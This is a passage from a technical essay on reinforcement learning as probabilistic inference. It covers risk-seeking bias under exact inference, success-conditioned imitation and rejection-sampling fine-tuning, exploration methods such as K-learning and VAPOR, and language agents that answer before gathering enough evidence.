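One can defend the correction as principled, because every use of variational inference restricts the family of distributions. The family used here contains exactly the trajectory distributions that some policy could produce in the real environment, and finding the member closest to the posterior is a well-posed problem. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) states the assumption as the agent's belief that it has no control over the dynamics except through its actions. That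 belief is true for most agents, and using true information is consistent with good inference. Ziebart's causal entropy method had already addressed the same problem in a different way.

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) offers a different defence, arguing that planning is a distinct kind of inference. It writes several kinds of inference as one optimisation problem in which only the entropy term changes. For an ordinary posterior, that term includes the randomness of both the actions and the next states, while for planning it includes only the randomness of each next state given the current state and action. The paper proves that the planning version gives the best achievable exponential utility.

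But this does not remove the bias toward risk. With an exponential of the return at β = 1, the planner would always gamble, since 2.72 exceeds 1. At β = 10 it would never gamble, since −0.21 is below 1. The planning objective becomes ordinary expected reward only in the limit of large β. Unlike the posterior policy, the planner does not return to choosing evenly in that limit, because its objective does not reward random actions.

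Experiments by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues suggest that these distinctions matter more when the environment is more random. They generated 5,000 small planning problems of varying randomness. In highly random problems, an approximate version of their planning inference chose better actions than every other type of inference they tried. In nearly deterministic ones, exact methods that look for the most probable plan did better. On six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition, their method had a clear advantage over the strongest older one in the two most random sets. A designer whose environment is almost deterministic may reasonably care more about the quality of the approximation than about the type of inference.

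The opposing answer is that the correction adds something that inference lacks. In ordinary variational inference, we restrict the family of distributions because computing power is limited, and a larger family is better because it gives a closer approximation. In the gamble, freeing the dynamics raises the bound from −4.47 to −2.81, but the agent's real average payoff falls from 0.72 to −0.19. The aim of approximating the posterior cannot explain why anyone should prefer the worse approximation. The reason to prefer it is that the agent chooses whether to gamble but not whether it wins. In the graphical model, both are conditional probabilities, and Bayes' rule treats them the same way. Decision theory starts from the division between choices and chance, and influence diagrams, the graphical models made for decision problems, draw the two as different kinds of node.

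The second answer explains more. After the division is made, the rest of the calculation is ordinary variational inference, but the division is an input, like the prior and the temperature. This is no reason to avoid the correction, but it does count against the claim that good behaviour follows simply from conditioning on success. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". That is right for a designer who wants a high average payoff. Still, the inference correctly computes what a successful agent probably did, although the designer needed to know what an agent should do.

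### Risk-seeking as a chosen attitude

The exact-inference backup is older than this use of it. Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) studied agents that maximise a certainty equivalent, which is the sure payoff that an agent values exactly as much as a gamble. For an agent whose utility is the exponential of its payoff $x$ divided by β, this is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(x/\beta)\big],$$

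which is the term that appeared in the backup. The figure of 2.72 is thus the gamble's certainty equivalent at β = 1. An agent with this utility would refuse a sure 2.70 to take a gamble that loses money on average. That may be an unwise preference, but it involves no false belief: the agent knows that it will probably lose and values the prize enough to try.

Howard and Matheson assumed constant risk sensitivity, which means that adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the agent's choices. The same property made the exponential attractive for the optimality variable. Under exact inference, a designer who chooses the exponential because only differences in reward should matter is therefore also choosing an attitude to risk, perhaps without noticing.

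Granados and colleagues note that, for large β, the certainty equivalent is roughly the average plus the variance divided by 2β. The gamble's variance is 3.24, so at β = 10 the approximation adds 0.16 to the average and gives −0.24, close to the exact −0.21. At β = 1 the approximation gives 1.22 and is useless, because the rare win dominates the certainty equivalent.

Reversing the sign in the exponential makes the agent risk-averse. Jacobson's *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (1973) solved two control problems with exponential criteria and showed that their controllers match those of two games, one cooperative and one noncooperative. *Tractable Optimism* similarly describes a risk-seeking controller as planning as if nature were "angelic" and chose favourable transitions, and a risk-averse one as planning as if nature were "demonic". According to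 QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, Whittle extended Jacobson's approach in 1981 and 1990, and Hansen and co-workers reinterpreted it in 1999 as an economic preference.

Ito and Kashima put the exact posterior, Levine's correction and risk aversion on a single scale. They replace the KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a special case, and show that its order sets a risk parameter η. With rewards in place of their costs, the backup is

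$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)-\frac{\beta}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp\big(-\eta V_{t+1}(s')/\beta\big)\big].$$

The exact posterior is the limit as η approaches −1, and Levine's correction is the limit as η approaches zero. For the gamble at β = 1:

| η | Attitude to risk | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (limit) | Risk-seeking: the exact posterior | 2.72 | 85% |
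| −0.5 | Mildly risk-seeking | 1.14 | 53% |
| 0 (limit) | Risk-neutral: Levine's correction | −0.40 | 20% |
| 1 | Risk-averse | −0.89 | 13% |

Using exact inference does not make −1 the right setting for a particular task. Kataoka and colleagues, who extend the equivalence to continuous-time systems, suggest risk aversion for self-driving cars and medical robots, where a rare failure could do great harm. They think risk-seeking may be useful in finance and in exploring unknown environments. Bhole and co-workers' 2025 formulation lets a designer make this choice, because it weights departures from the prior policy and from the true dynamics separately. Plain exact inference uses β for both, so letting the agent depart further from its prior also makes it more risk-seeking.

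### Checking a particular policy

The first question is whether chance affects the results of the policy's actions. Ito and Kashima prove that with deterministic dynamics the optimal policy is the same for every value of η in the range they consider, even though that policy is random. A language model that writes a single answer has deterministic dynamics, but chance can still affect its score. If a grader scores inconsistently, selecting answers that happened to score well favours those whose scores vary widely, while training on the average score does not. Chance also plays a part when a model uses tools whose results vary.

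If chance matters and the training method is known, how the method treats random outcomes usually shows whether the policy counts on luck. A method that averages returns over all outcomes is risk-neutral. One that averages exponentiated returns, or discards failures before copying what remains, is likely to be risk-seeking. If the system also predicts its own results, comparing those predictions with the actual results is a good check. In the gamble at β = 1, the average payoff under the exact posterior is 4.28, but the policy's actual average is −0.19.

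A tester who can observe only behaviour can change the spread of a gamble while keeping its average the same. If the choice is between a sure payoff of 0 and a coin flip for plus or minus 1, with an even prior and β = 1, the corrected policy chooses the flip 50 per cent of the time and the exact posterior policy chooses it 61 per cent of the time. When the stakes rise to plus or minus 3, the corrected policy stays at 50 per cent and the exact posterior policy rises to 91 per cent. The change is more informative than either figure alone, because a prior that favours coin flips would raise both.

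Granados and colleagues use a test with three actions that separates the attitudes more sharply. The first action pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, the second pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the third always pays 1. Their averages are 1, 2 and 1. A strongly risk-seeking agent prefers the first, a risk-neutral agent the second, and a strongly risk-averse agent the third. An agent that chooses the first may have learned from a sample that left out the losing outcomes, or its designer may have wanted it to seek risk. The choice is the same either way, so the tester also has to find out what the designer intended.

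## What a model learns when it imitates only successful attempts

Developers often remove failures from a model's training data. They let an existing policy make many attempts at a task, mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and train the model to predict the actions in the successful ones. Researchers call this success conditioning. In a variant, developers keep every attempt but label it with its return, and train the model to predict each action from the situation and the label. They then ask for good behaviour by supplying a high label.

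Imitating only successful attempts is a more literal Bayesian update than one that relies on an optimality variable. The prior is the policy that made the attempts, and the evidence is that someone checked an attempt and found that it succeeded. This meets Ortega's condition that the evidence be a random variable in the same probability model as the prior. But the model may still learn actions that succeeded by luck, because the successful runs leave out those in which the same actions failed.

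### Filtering attempts and labelling them

Training a language model to imitate only successful attempts is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard way to train language model agents. On software repair tasks, it means discarding every run whose patch fails the tests.

The filter often requires more than a correct answer. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains a weather-reporting agent this way, in some versions as preparation for reinforcement learning. A run qualifies only if its answer gets full marks, it called the required tool and its output is well formed. The developers then keep at most two runs per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, fewer turns and shorter responses, in that order. If we call the trained model a posterior, the evidence it is conditioned on is therefore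 that a run was correct, cleanly executed and brief.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) filters the model's attempts between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The model from the first round makes four attempts at each query, and the developers train the earlier pretrained checkpoint on the about one million examples that remain after filtering. The Bayesian prior is the policy that produced the attempts, not the checkpoint, which is only where the optimisation starts.

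The version with labels came from robotics and games. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) observed that a mediocre attempt is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return, so training can use every attempt. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied this to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, training it on sequences of states, actions and returns-to-go, meaning the reward still to come. At test time, the user sets a target return and the model predicts an action. After each step, the program reduces the target by the reward just received. In one experiment, a model trained only on random walks through a graph produced shortest paths when the target was the highest return.

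On nine sets of simulated locomotion data, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a strong method that estimates the value of actions, averaged 63.9, and imitating all the data averaged 46.4. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data. On most tasks the Decision Transformer did about as well as the best of these, so asking the model for a high return works much like training it only on high-return data. The transformer itself may matter little, because Rawat reports that a small, simple network given the same kind of label matched it on most of these tasks.

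### When a high return was luck

These benchmarks were deterministic or nearly so. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested return labels where chance matters. Its simplest environment has three actions, which the policy that collected the data chose equally often. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third is also a gamble that loses on average. Among the attempts that returned exactly 1, two thirds took the first action and one third took the second. A model that imitates these attempts averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data cannot help, because the model has learned the proportions correctly.

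They also built two harder tests. One was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Part of the data came from a player who just stacked pieces in that column, hoping the opponent wouldn't block it. The other was a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The table shows the best average return each method reached, out of a maximum of 1.

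| Task | Return labels | CQL | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two figures for Connect Four, 0.8 in its results table and a ceiling of 0.2 in its text. The lower figure is more likely to be right because a simpler network with the same labels reached 0.24.

The corrected method, ESPER, clusters attempts so that knowing an attempt's cluster does not help predict what the environment did, then labels each attempt with its cluster's average return. In the gambling task, a cluster might contain all the attempts that took the same action, so a lucky gamble gets the label −2.5 instead of 1. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably produce a requested outcome only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's odds unchanged. Exact inference violates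 this condition when it updates the dynamics along with the actions.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) replaces the return label with a learned summary of the future, and penalises the summary for containing information about chance events. In a grid world with slippery ice and mostly poor data, this method still learned reasonable policies, while the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation.

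An example from Yang and colleagues makes it less clear that imitating success fails. Suppose a good option succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a bad option 10 per cent, but the old policy picks the good option only 10 per cent of the time and the bad one otherwise. Each option then supplies 9 successes per 100 attempts, so the imitator chooses evenly between them and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. They rightly call this highly suboptimal, because always picking the good option would succeed 90 per cent of the time, but the old policy succeeded only 18 per cent of the time.

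### What one round achieves

Daniel Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that such a gain is no accident. Write $\pi_0$ for the old policy and $\pi_+$ for the policy that imitates its successes exactly. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}.$$

A model that imitates only successful attempts gives each action its old probability times its chance of success, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The chance of success is an ordinary average over what the environment might do and what the old policy might do later. A gamble that succeeds one time in ten therefore gets a weight of one tenth, no matter how good the successful outcome is.

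Russo then shows that three quantities are exactly equal in every state. One is the relative improvement: the proportional rise in the chance of success if the new policy picks the current action and the old policy does the rest. Another is the size of the change in the policy, measured by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi_+(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

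The remaining quantity, action-influence, measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. It is the variance of the actions' success probabilities divided by the square of their mean, with each action weighted by how often the old policy chose it. In the example from Yang and colleagues, all three quantities are 1.78. The success rate rises from 18 to 50 per cent, a relative gain of 178 per cent.

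When action-influence is small, imitating only successful attempts fails because it leaves the policy almost unchanged. In Russo's example, one option succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with probability 0.505, and the old policy chooses evenly between them. The imitator picks them 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, which raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always picking the better option would give 0.505, so one round closes 1 per cent of the gap.

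A developer can easily detect this kind of failure by computing the chi-squared divergence using the two models' probabilities at the states in the successful attempts, which requires no new runs or scoring. If the update was exact, a small divergence means a small improvement. If it was not, the equality between divergence and improvement need not hold, and a large divergence may be the result of training error.

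The equality also explains what the imitator is optimal for. A trust-region method looks for the largest improvement within a limited distance of the old policy. It needs the limit because its estimate of improvement assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one, which is roughly true only if the two are similar. Russo proves that imitating success is the exact solution to a problem of this kind. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, with each state weighted by how often it appears in successful attempts. The limit equals the average action-influence, so nobody has to choose it.

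A limit on chi-squared divergence restricts actions the old policy rarely took much more tightly than a limit on KL divergence does. Suppose the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 times. A new policy can take it at most about 1 per cent of the time under a chi-squared limit of 1, compared with about 16 per cent under a limit of 1 nat on the KL divergence from the new policy to the old. Imitating success is therefore a cautious method, and it is slow to raise the probability of a rare but excellent action.

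Exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success never lowers the success rate, whether or not the environment is deterministic. In every state, the new policy shifts probability towards actions that had an above-average chance of success under the old policy. Making this shift at one step cannot lower the chance of success, and neither can making it at later steps as well.

### Lucky draws in the training data

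Russo warns that successful attempts contain both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, and that the imitator can copy only the actions.

Suppose the delivery robot now has a deadline and can take the lift or the stairs. The lift comes promptly one time in five, and otherwise the parcel is late. The stairs succeed 60 per cent of the time. If the robot has been choosing evenly, 100 runs contain 10 successes by lift and 30 by stairs, so a model that imitates only those successes takes the lift a quarter of the time. Its success rate is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 50 per cent, up from 40 per cent. In its training data, however, the lift always came promptly and every parcel arrived on time. A developer who used those runs to predict the new policy's performance would greatly overestimate it.

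When success depends partly on luck, errors of imitation can also do more harm. Russo proves that a model's success rate differs from the exact imitator's by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is how far the model's training loss is above the lowest possible. $M$ is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often a state appears in successful attempts to how often it appears when the exact imitator acts. A prompt lift appears in 25 per cent of the robot's successful runs but in 5 per cent of the exact imitator's runs, so $M$ is 5. With an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the bound is 22 percentage points. When a language model writes a single answer, the dynamics are deterministic, so $M$ is 1 and the bound for the same loss is 10 points.

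### When a high return stands in for success

Russo's guarantee is compatible with the failures that Paster and colleagues found because the two results measure different things. In the gambling environment, the model imitates attempts that returned exactly 1. The policy that collected the data achieved this return 50 per cent of the time, and the imitator achieves it 83 per cent of the time, an increase that Russo's theorem requires. The average return also rose. Both gambles lose on average, so the old policy must have averaged below −0.5, while the imitator averages −0.17. This is still well below the safe action's return of 1, because aiming for a return of exactly 1 is different from aiming for a high average return.

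A different standard of success can lower the average payoff. In the gamble used earlier to test for optimism, one option always pays 1, and the other pays 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The old policy chooses each option half the time and averages 0.30.

| What counts as success | Chance for the sure action | Chance for the gamble | Probability of gambling afterwards | Average payoff afterwards |
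|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff above 0 | 100% | 10% | 9% | 0.87 |
| Payoff above 2 | 0% | 10% | 100% | −0.40 |
| A random label, with probability proportional to the rescaled payoff | 33% | 10% | 23% | 0.68 |
| A random label, with probability exponential in the payoff (β = 1) | 1.8% | 10.2% | 85% | −0.19 |

With a threshold of 2, every success is a winning gamble, so the imitator always gambles. Its chance of beating the threshold doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, but its average payoff falls from 0.30 to −0.40. The theorem holds for beating the threshold, which is not what the designer really cared about.

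The last row shows the exact posterior that relied on luck, with the optimality variable treated as a real label and 5 subtracted from every payoff as before. Conditioning on that label raises the label's probability from 6.0 to 8.9 per cent, again as the theorem requires. The update is sound, and the agent becomes risk-seeking because the exponential gives a payoff of 5 about 55 times the weight of a payoff of 1.

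Russo uses the label in the third row to extend his guarantee from yes-or-no successes to average returns. For the analysis, he rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and marks each attempt a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The overall chance of success then equals the average rescaled return, so an update that cannot lower the chance of success also cannot lower the average return.

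Thresholds can still be useful, and in the table a threshold of 0 does better than the proportional label. Russo gives an exact formula for the gain from a substitute standard relative to the gain from the proportional label. It multiplies how much more sharply the substitute separates the actions by how well its ranking of them correlates with the true one. In his example, 99 of 100 options have widely scattered payoffs averaging 0.5, and one has payoffs concentrated near 0.9. Proportional labels barely help, raising the best option's probability only from 1 to 1.8 per cent. Moderately high thresholds do much better, because the best option usually passes and the others usually don't. Very high thresholds favour the scattered options, whose payoffs are sometimes close to 1, and the average payoff falls below that of the old policy.

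Return labels carry the same risk when the user requests too high a return. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a return of 10, and another gives 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. A model asked for 100 always picks the second action and averages 1 instead of 10. Rawat describes the general fault as choosing actions whose returns have a high upper tail instead of a high average. In Kumar and colleagues' derivation, the model imitates attempts at each return level without weighting them, and the designer picks target returns with probabilities weighted by the exponential of the return. Together, these steps give the exponential posterior over attempts, although the training loss contains no reward.

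If nothing is random except the policy itself, a threshold doesn't create this problem. The exact imitator's runs then have the same distribution as the successful runs, so every one of them passes the threshold. This applies to a language model that writes one answer for a consistent grader, but not to one with unreliable tools or an inconsistent grader.

### Repeating the round

Because a single round changes the policy so little, developers often repeat it, using the new policy to generate the next set of attempts. Russo did not settle what happens over many rounds. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under mild conditions exact rounds converge to the best performance possible using only the actions that the starting policy sometimes took. Convergence can be slow. In the example with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505,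 each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by 1.02, so it takes about 230 rounds to choose it 99 per cent of the time. Brun and Sun regard the slowness as partly an advantage, because gradual change keeps learning stable.

For a single choice, the policy after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,P(\text{success}\mid a)^k$. This is the posterior given that the same action would succeed $k$ times in a row. It is also the exponential posterior from the sky example, with the logarithm of the success probability as the reward and β equal to $1/k$. That reward already averages over luck, so more rounds, which lower β, move the policy toward the action most likely to succeed. With the exponential label, repeated updates instead make the agent gamble more.

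Real training also uses limited samples and fits them imperfectly. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Both methods trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same counting puzzles with the same answer checker. On puzzles that the model could sometimes solve, one round of filtering and imitation left accuracy on new puzzles at 66.9 per cent, against 67.3 before training, while GRPO reached 77.8. Three rounds of imitation reached 70.1, closing about 30 per cent of the gap between one round and GRPO. These results come from one small model and one artificial task.

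Russo's analysis suggests two reasons for the difference. The first is that training weights states by how often they appear in successful attempts, so hard problems have little influence on a model that cannot fit everything. In Chaudhry's mixed set of puzzles, hard ones made up 34 per cent of the prompts but only 7 per cent of the successful answers. The second reason is how often developers collect new attempts. Russo proves that if they do so after every small training step, imitating success becomes REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Chaudhry refreshed the attempts 3 times for repeated imitation and 300 times for GRPO, which also learned from failures.

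Failed attempts can also help imitation. Slinko and colleagues had a second model judge each step of the unsuccessful software repairs, then trained on the steps it judged correct, keeping the mistakes as context. The share of problems solved rose by 3.7 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent when they discarded failed runs. The resulting model is not simply the old policy conditioned on success, because some of its training examples come from failed attempts.

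## What the posterior leaves out about the agent's own uncertainty

The delivery robot could not predict whether the lift would come promptly, but the calculation assumed that it does so one time in five. A robot in a new building would have to learn that figure. Its uncertainty about the figure is epistemic, meaning that the agent can reduce it by learning. Its uncertainty about the next wait is also due to chance, and that part remains however often the robot takes the lift.

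An agent that is ignorant in this way has a reason to explore, meaning to take actions in order to learn from their results, but the posterior as usually constructed does not give it that reason.

### One unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this with a problem that has only one unknown. An agent chooses repeatedly from a list of actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent does not know which. All the others give slightly less than 1, say 0.999. Trying the second action once reveals its reward for all future tries.

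Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely. If the second action's reward turns out to be −2, trying it once loses 3 compared with taking the certain reward of 1, so the average loss over both possibilities is 1.5. If its reward is +2, never trying it loses 1 in every round. That adds up to 100 over 100 rounds, or an average of 50 over both possibilities.

Trying the second action is therefore right whenever more than three rounds remain. These losses are the agent's regret, which is how much less it earns than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

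The inference policy rarely tries the second action, whose expected reward is 0, because it weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward divided by β. With ten actions and β = 1, the second action has a weight of 1 and the others about 2.72 each, so the agent picks the second 3.9 per cent of the time and takes 25 rounds on average to try it. With 100 actions, it takes 270 rounds. With ten actions and β lowered to 0.2, it takes about 1,330. Raising β shortens the wait, but even an agent that chooses at random takes as many rounds, on average, as there are actions.

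An agent that was certain the second action's reward was 0 would have the same policy, because the calculation uses only each action's average reward under the agent's beliefs. The policy therefore doesn't reflect the difference between an action known to give no reward and one that averages 0 but may be the best. The "posterior" is not the agent's degree of belief that an action is best, since it gives the second action 3.9 per cent when the probability that this action is best is 50 per cent.

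Bayesian inference can account for this uncertainty if a designer makes the agent's beliefs part of the state and counts the return over all the remaining rounds, so that information has later value. With ten actions and many rounds ahead, Levine's corrected update then picks the unknown action first about 13 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 76 per cent at β = 0.2. But O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this calculation is feasible only in very small problems. They also grant that algorithms from the inference framework perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck.

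### K-learning and Thompson sampling

Their repair, K-learning, changes the order of two operations. It averages the exponential over the agent's beliefs, where the usual policy takes the exponential of the average:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{beliefs}}\big[\exp\big(Q^{*}(s,a)/\beta\big)\big],$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of the action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. At β = 1, the unknown action now has a weight of $(e^{2}+e^{-2})/2 = 3.76$, more than any other action.

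| β | Usual inference policy: chance of trying the unknown action | K-learning: chance of trying it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 89% |

The formula is the one that made exact inference count on luck. Optimism does harm when the uncertainty is chance, because a lucky roll does not make the next roll any better. When the uncertainty is ignorance, a good surprise lasts and the agent can drop a bad action after one try. The full version of K-learning keeps the two apart:

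$$K(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta\,n(s,a)}+\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}[p(s'\mid s,a)]\,V(s').$$

The equation takes a plain average over next states, so the agent does not assume it will be lucky. The middle term is a bonus for the agent's uncertainty about an action, and it shrinks as the agent learns. Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and σ sets the scale of its uncertainty.

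Thompson sampling is an older method, dating from 1933. Before each episode, the agent picks one possible environment at random, weighted by how probable it considers each, and acts as if that environment were the real one. The probability that it chooses a policy therefore equals the probability it assigns to that policy being the best. In the problem with one unknown action, it tries that action with probability one half in each round until it learns the result. Its average regret is 2, compared with 1.5 for the best possible policy and at most 2.2 for K-learning. The regret of the usual inference policy grows with the number of actions, even at the most favourable temperature.

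O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner. In a grid of 20 rows, an agent that chooses at random moves right all 20 times in about one in a million episodes. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well as the grid grew, while soft Q-learning, which uses the usual inference policy, did not. Versions with small neural networks showed the same pattern.

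### When finding out takes several steps

A long search requires an agent to be consistent as well as curious. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of $L$ states. At each state, the agent can move right for a tiny negative reward or leave for zero reward. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which.

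The optimal plan is either to leave at once or to go all the way, so at every state the probability that moving right is the best action is 50 per cent. An agent that moves right with that probability at each state almost never reaches the end. Nearly every time, it goes part of the way and then leaves, which is wrong in both possible worlds.

Tarbouriech and colleagues instead call a state and action jointly optimal if the best policy for the real environment would reach that state and take that action there. The agent then uses the probability, under its beliefs, that the pair is optimal. Once the agent has moved right, it keeps going, because the best policy would have reached that state only in the world that pays +1.

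| Policy | Chance of moving right at the first state | Chance at later states | Expected episodes to reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual inference policy | 50% | 50% | At least of order $2^L$ |
| Probability that the action is optimal | 50% | 50% | At least of order $2^L$ |
| Probability that state and action are optimal | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| VAPOR | 100% | 100% | 1 |

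Computing this probability is intractable in most problems, and VAPOR is their approximation to it. If λ(s,a) is the probability that a policy visits a pair, VAPOR looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]+\sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log\lambda(s,a)}\Big),$$

summed over the steps of an episode. The second term is a bonus for pairs whose reward the agent knows poorly. When σ reaches zero the bonus disappears, and the agent simply maximises expected reward. Under the usual construction with a fixed β, the policy stays random even after there is nothing left to learn.

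The paper proves that VAPOR's average regret over $T$ steps grows no faster than $L\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. This bound matches the best known results for Thompson sampling and K-learning under the same assumptions. The three methods are also closely related. Thompson sampling, averaged over its random draws, visits each state-action pair with exactly the probability that the pair is optimal, and K-learning is roughly VAPOR with a single temperature for all pairs.

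On DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than both. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks reached a standard agent's peak score in about half as many frames, and the peak score of the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two thirds as many. The guarantees depend on an explicit model of what the agent does not know. Language models have no such model readily available, so the repair is harder to apply to them.

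### Language agents that answer too early

An agent trying to answer a question must choose at every turn whether to look further or commit to an answer. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, built tests in which a simulator can compute exactly what the evidence supports. In one, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. After it has lifted two of four cups without finding it, the cylinder is under one of the other two, each with probability one half, and lifting one more would show which.

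Three untrained vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters gave 76 to 87 per cent of their answers too early across three benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, an answer counted as too early if the exact posterior of the leading answer was below 95 per cent. The third has no exact posterior, so an answer there counted as too early if the agent had not met the task's evidence requirements.

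When the models had to list the answers that were still possible before each action, they often listed several and answered anyway. Depending on the model and benchmark, they did so on 3 to 68 per cent of the turns on which the evidence was insufficient and their own list contained more than one answer. A failure to recognise their own uncertainty therefore does not explain why they answered too soon.

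Reinforcement learning on the final answer lowered accuracy on average, by 1.0 percentage point with GRPO and by 5.1 with proximal policy optimisation. The reward does favour looking further, since a guess between two cups is right half the time and lifting one more cup makes the answer nearly certain. But this reward was hard to learn from. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer, and GRPO has nothing to compare when every attempt in a group fails. After 50 updates, this happened in 19 to 53 per cent of groups.

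Sin and colleagues then rewarded each action according to its probability under a teacher that looks ahead using the exact posterior. With two cups left, another lift scores about 0 and an answer scores −7.42, even if the answer is right. The premature share fell to 44–46 per cent, and accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 points on average. The trained models answered against their own open list on only 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of the relevant turns.

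The trained models improved because they waited for more evidence before answering. Their lists were not consistently more accurate than before, and their answers were no more accurate for the same amount of evidence. Rewarding only the accuracy of the list, not the action, left one model at 24.6 per cent on the games it had trained on, against 24.5 per cent without training. One version of the method multiplies the old policy by exponentiated reward, as in the sky example, so an inference-style update can teach an agent to gather evidence before it answers if the reward takes account of that evidence. But the method needs a simulator that has access to the evidence, and on the hardest benchmark the trained models still gave 84 to 90 per cent of their answers too early.

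Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran the model through 3,194 decisions in a grid with a key and a locked door, and trained small classifiers called probes to read its estimate of its situation from its internal activations. They then measured how much value the chosen action lost compared with the best action under that estimate. The average loss fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although the estimate became less certain. The measure is rough because the values come from a fitted model that predicted only 45 per cent of new actions after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four actions.

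### Treating one's own guess as evidence

A premature guess does further damage if the model then treats it as correct. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how this happens using two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, which leave out what the expert knew.

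The model is a perfect predictor. It gives each box a 50 per cent chance of being the expert's choice, and once it observes the choice, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if it were the expert's, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being there. It would have done the same for the other box had it picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

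Write θ for the hidden fact (where the prize is), $a$ for the action and $o$ for what the agent then observes. Conditioning treats the action as evidence:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

Intervening treats it as something the agent did without knowing θ, which the notation "do" marks:

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

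Conditioning on an action and intervening on it differ only in the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. The calculation should include this factor when the expert acts but not when the model acts. Before the box is open, conditioning gives a 100 per cent chance of a prize, while intervening gives 50 per cent.

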